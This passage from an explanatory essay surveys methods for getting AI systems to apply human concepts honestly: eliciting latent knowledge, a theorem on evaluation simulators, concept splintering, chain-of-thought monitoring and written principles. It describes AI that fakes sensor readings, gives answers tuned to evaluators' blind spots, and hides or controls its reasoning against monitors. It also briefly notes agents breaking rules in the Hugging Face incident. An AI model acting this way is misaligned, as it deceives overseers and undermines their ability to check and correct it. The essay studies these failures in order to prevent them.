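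It is therefore plausible that "dead", "locked" and "owned by" come close to qualifying in ordinary cases and that "harm", "reasonable" and "undue pressure" don't, though this ranking is a guess.

### Asking the system what it knows

People could also let a system keep its own concepts and ask it questions in human ones. An agent that predicts what people will say must model human concepts to some extent, even if it doesn't think in them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why honest answers may still be hard to get. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), for which they wrote it, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

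"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system controls its locks and other devices. It considers many plans, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one, and carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly. The plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks perfect.

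To predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?". People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, including obvious tampering, and hope that it will also answer honestly about cases they can't follow.

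The training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator works out the answer from the system's model of the world. If that model records what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. Both give the right answer in every training case, but when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

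Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 1% wrong in a predictable way. The direct translator is then marked wrong on 100 questions and the human simulator on none, so training favours the simulator.

Even without mistakes, the result may depend on how much the system's concepts differ from ours. If training favours simple solutions, a direct translator should have an advantage when the concepts are similar, because the translation is short. The translation gets longer as the concepts diverge, while a simulation of human judgement stays about the same length. A system that is good at predicting people may already have built most of that simulation, so the ability that makes honest translation possible also makes the dishonest shortcut easier.

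More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them, and because people would have to keep adding more to protect themselves from their own security system.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for solutions and, at an early count, had awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight people. One approach in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn that reward by basing its answers on an irrelevant detail of the system's calculations.

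ARC limited the problem to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model knows. A solution would therefore not settle whether something unfamiliar counts as harm, but it could still help with many such cases. If a system knows that a factory's waste will make people ill in 30 years, an honest reporter could tell people, who could then decide for themselves that this is harm.

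### A theorem about honest answers

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. More than four years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that one large class of training methods can't guarantee an honest system.

They separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the answer that the agent's own model considers most probable. If Y is the quantity in question and Pr_A stands for the agent's probabilities, the answer y is honest when

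Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′.

An agent might answer questions about the weather using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. If its developers see the same measurements, they can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. They can reward only answers that seem right to them. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would consider most likely. This generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could be another machine.

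They proved two main results about agents that do as well as possible on the training objective:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn how those mistakes arise, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that it has no preference among agents that do equally well.

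For example, an engineer might correctly label thousands of pieces of software as working or faulty. An agent trained on those labels could learn to recognise faults, or it could learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The two abilities would give different answers only on software with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

Although the second result is called an impossibility, it shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. Real training methods also tend to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Developers therefore need a reason beyond correct feedback to expect their method to favour honesty. Friedl and colleagues suggest looking for one inside the network, where an honest agent and a simulator might differ even if their answers don't.

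They also assume in their proofs that the developers and the agent use the same variables, which leaves out differing ontologies. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. The theorem therefore shows that honest reporting is hard to guarantee even for a system with concepts like ours.

Some experiments are more encouraging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, in which language models could often estimate whether their own answers were right, and larger models did this better. Also in 2022, without using labels, Burns and colleagues found directions in models' internal activity that indicate whether a statement is true. Both results suggest that models contain knowledge they don't reliably express. But if researchers test such a method on questions that people can answer,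 they can't tell whether it tracks the truth or what well-informed people believe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes to use this hidden knowledge by telling the model, during training, how good each evaluator is. The evaluators range from poor to good, so that the model learns how the right response changes with the quality of the evaluation. When developers use the trained model, they ask it to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging. They hope it will extend the trend beyond the best evaluator seen in training. But the model could instead respond as if the judge were an unusually careful person who shares our blind spots, and no training case would reveal the difference.

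### Noticing when a concept no longer fits

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, wants systems to notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, so that a concept's label no longer clearly applies. He calls this model splintering and discusses it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about AI safety. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept sensibly to the new situation.

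Suppose a hospital system learned the rule "take organs only from the dead" before ventilators existed. It could restate the rule in terms of heartbeat, breathing or brain activity, and each version would agree with the original in every case so far. But the versions give different answers for a patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped working, so the system should stop and ask when it meets one.

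Learning more doesn't automatically set off the alarm. The system could discover a great deal about the chemistry of dead tissue and carry on, as long as all the versions still agreed about every patient. The method also works without a perfect definition of death, because the system only has to handle the cases it meets.

Deciding which versions to consider is a serious difficulty. "Without a heartbeat, or admitted after 2050" also fits every past case. If the system considers versions like this, it will find disagreements everywhere and never act. If it considers only natural ones, somebody has to say what makes a version natural, and a system with very different concepts might find other versions natural. It would then fail to flag a case where its versions all agreed with each other but not with ours.

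The system could also ask too many questions. If the versions disagree in 1% of cases, a system that makes a million decisions a day would ask 10,000 questions, and the people answering them would have little time for each.

Asking people works well when they know the answer but haven't stated it. But the doctors who first saw patients on ventilators had no answer ready because their own concept had splintered, and someone had to decide how to extend it. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an AI system might learn from how people deal with such cases, using their feedback where it can and continuing alone where they can no longer give useful feedback. Continuing alone is the hardest step to trust because nobody could check the results. How often a real system would notice splintering in time would have to be tested, since it can't be derived from the definitions.

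### Keeping the reasoning readable

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads these steps may see how a model is applying a rule before it acts. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But in a July 2025 paper, researchers from several laboratories warned that this readability could disappear. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had endorsed the paper.

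According to Pachocki, a model's reasoning is informative when developers reward the model for its results without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, because training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

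- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning down.

An earlier OpenAI study found that models struggled to control their written reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. That seems to have changed with GPT-6 Astra. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's own account of the model, Astra controls its written reasoning much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can do much more without writing any reasoning. The Stack reported that an independent review by the UK's AI Security Institute also found Astra's reasoning harder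 to monitor than that of earlier models.

The growth of unwritten reasoning matters most for rules stated in human terms. A model that has to write its plan in ordinary language must use words that people share, whatever concepts it uses internally. That constraint disappears if the model can make the same plan without writing anything.

Readable reasoning also doesn't reveal what a model means by its words. If a model writes "this computer is in scope", a reader will assume that the computer is part of the task, even if the model means only that no access control blocks it. The reader can spot the misunderstanding if the model gives its reason, for example "it isn't locked, so it's in scope". Monitoring therefore catches more when models explain their steps at length.

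Pachocki doesn't consider these problems insurmountable. He hopes to combine reading a model's written reasoning with monitors that directly access the network's internal activity. Such monitors wouldn't depend on what the model writes, but their designers would still need a way to tell whether the activity represents the truth or only what people would believe.

### Written principles with reasons

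A developer can also write down the principles behind its rules, explain them, and train a model to act on them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes this approach. The explanations could help the model handle cases that the training examples don't cover.

The system from earlier might interpret "in scope" as "part of the task" or as "not blocked by access controls". A million examples that fit both readings leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose the developers also explain the rule by saying that the owner of a computer should decide who uses it. If developers who meant "part of the task" would be 20 times as likely to give this reason as developers who meant "not blocked", then reading it multiplies the odds of the intended meaning, "part of the task", by 20.

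This calculation concerns only what the system believes its developers meant, and training must also lead it to act on that belief. The explanation is written in human terms, so a system with an odd concept of "owner" could misread it too, though it would have to misread several connected ideas in a consistent way.

Pachocki notes that the evaluator that judges whether a model's actions fit the written principles is usually another AI system. The model is therefore judged against the evaluator's interpretation of the principles, rather than the principles themselves. Friedl and colleagues' first result suggests that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, a capable enough model will learn to satisfy the evaluator even where it is wrong.

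Some developers rely instead on what a model has already learned from human writing. They train it on texts that encourage good behaviour, or try to bring out the well-behaved characters among the many it can imitate. This approach could give a model a richer understanding of words like "harm" than any list of principles, since it draws on how people use them in many settings. But later training on very hard goals can override its effects.

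Training on principles seems to have carried over unevenly to an unfamiliar situation in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents kept one rule and broke others. But a single incident can't show whether better explanations would have helped. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he credits several advances that OpenAI had long been working on, so the improvement doesn't show what written principles contribute.

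A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same examples, give only one the reasons behind the rules, and compare them on cases where different readings of the rules lead to different actions, such as finding a computer that somebody forgot to lock. The result would cover only cases that people can judge. To extend it to other cases, researchers would need to know how models generalise. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of this and is unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.
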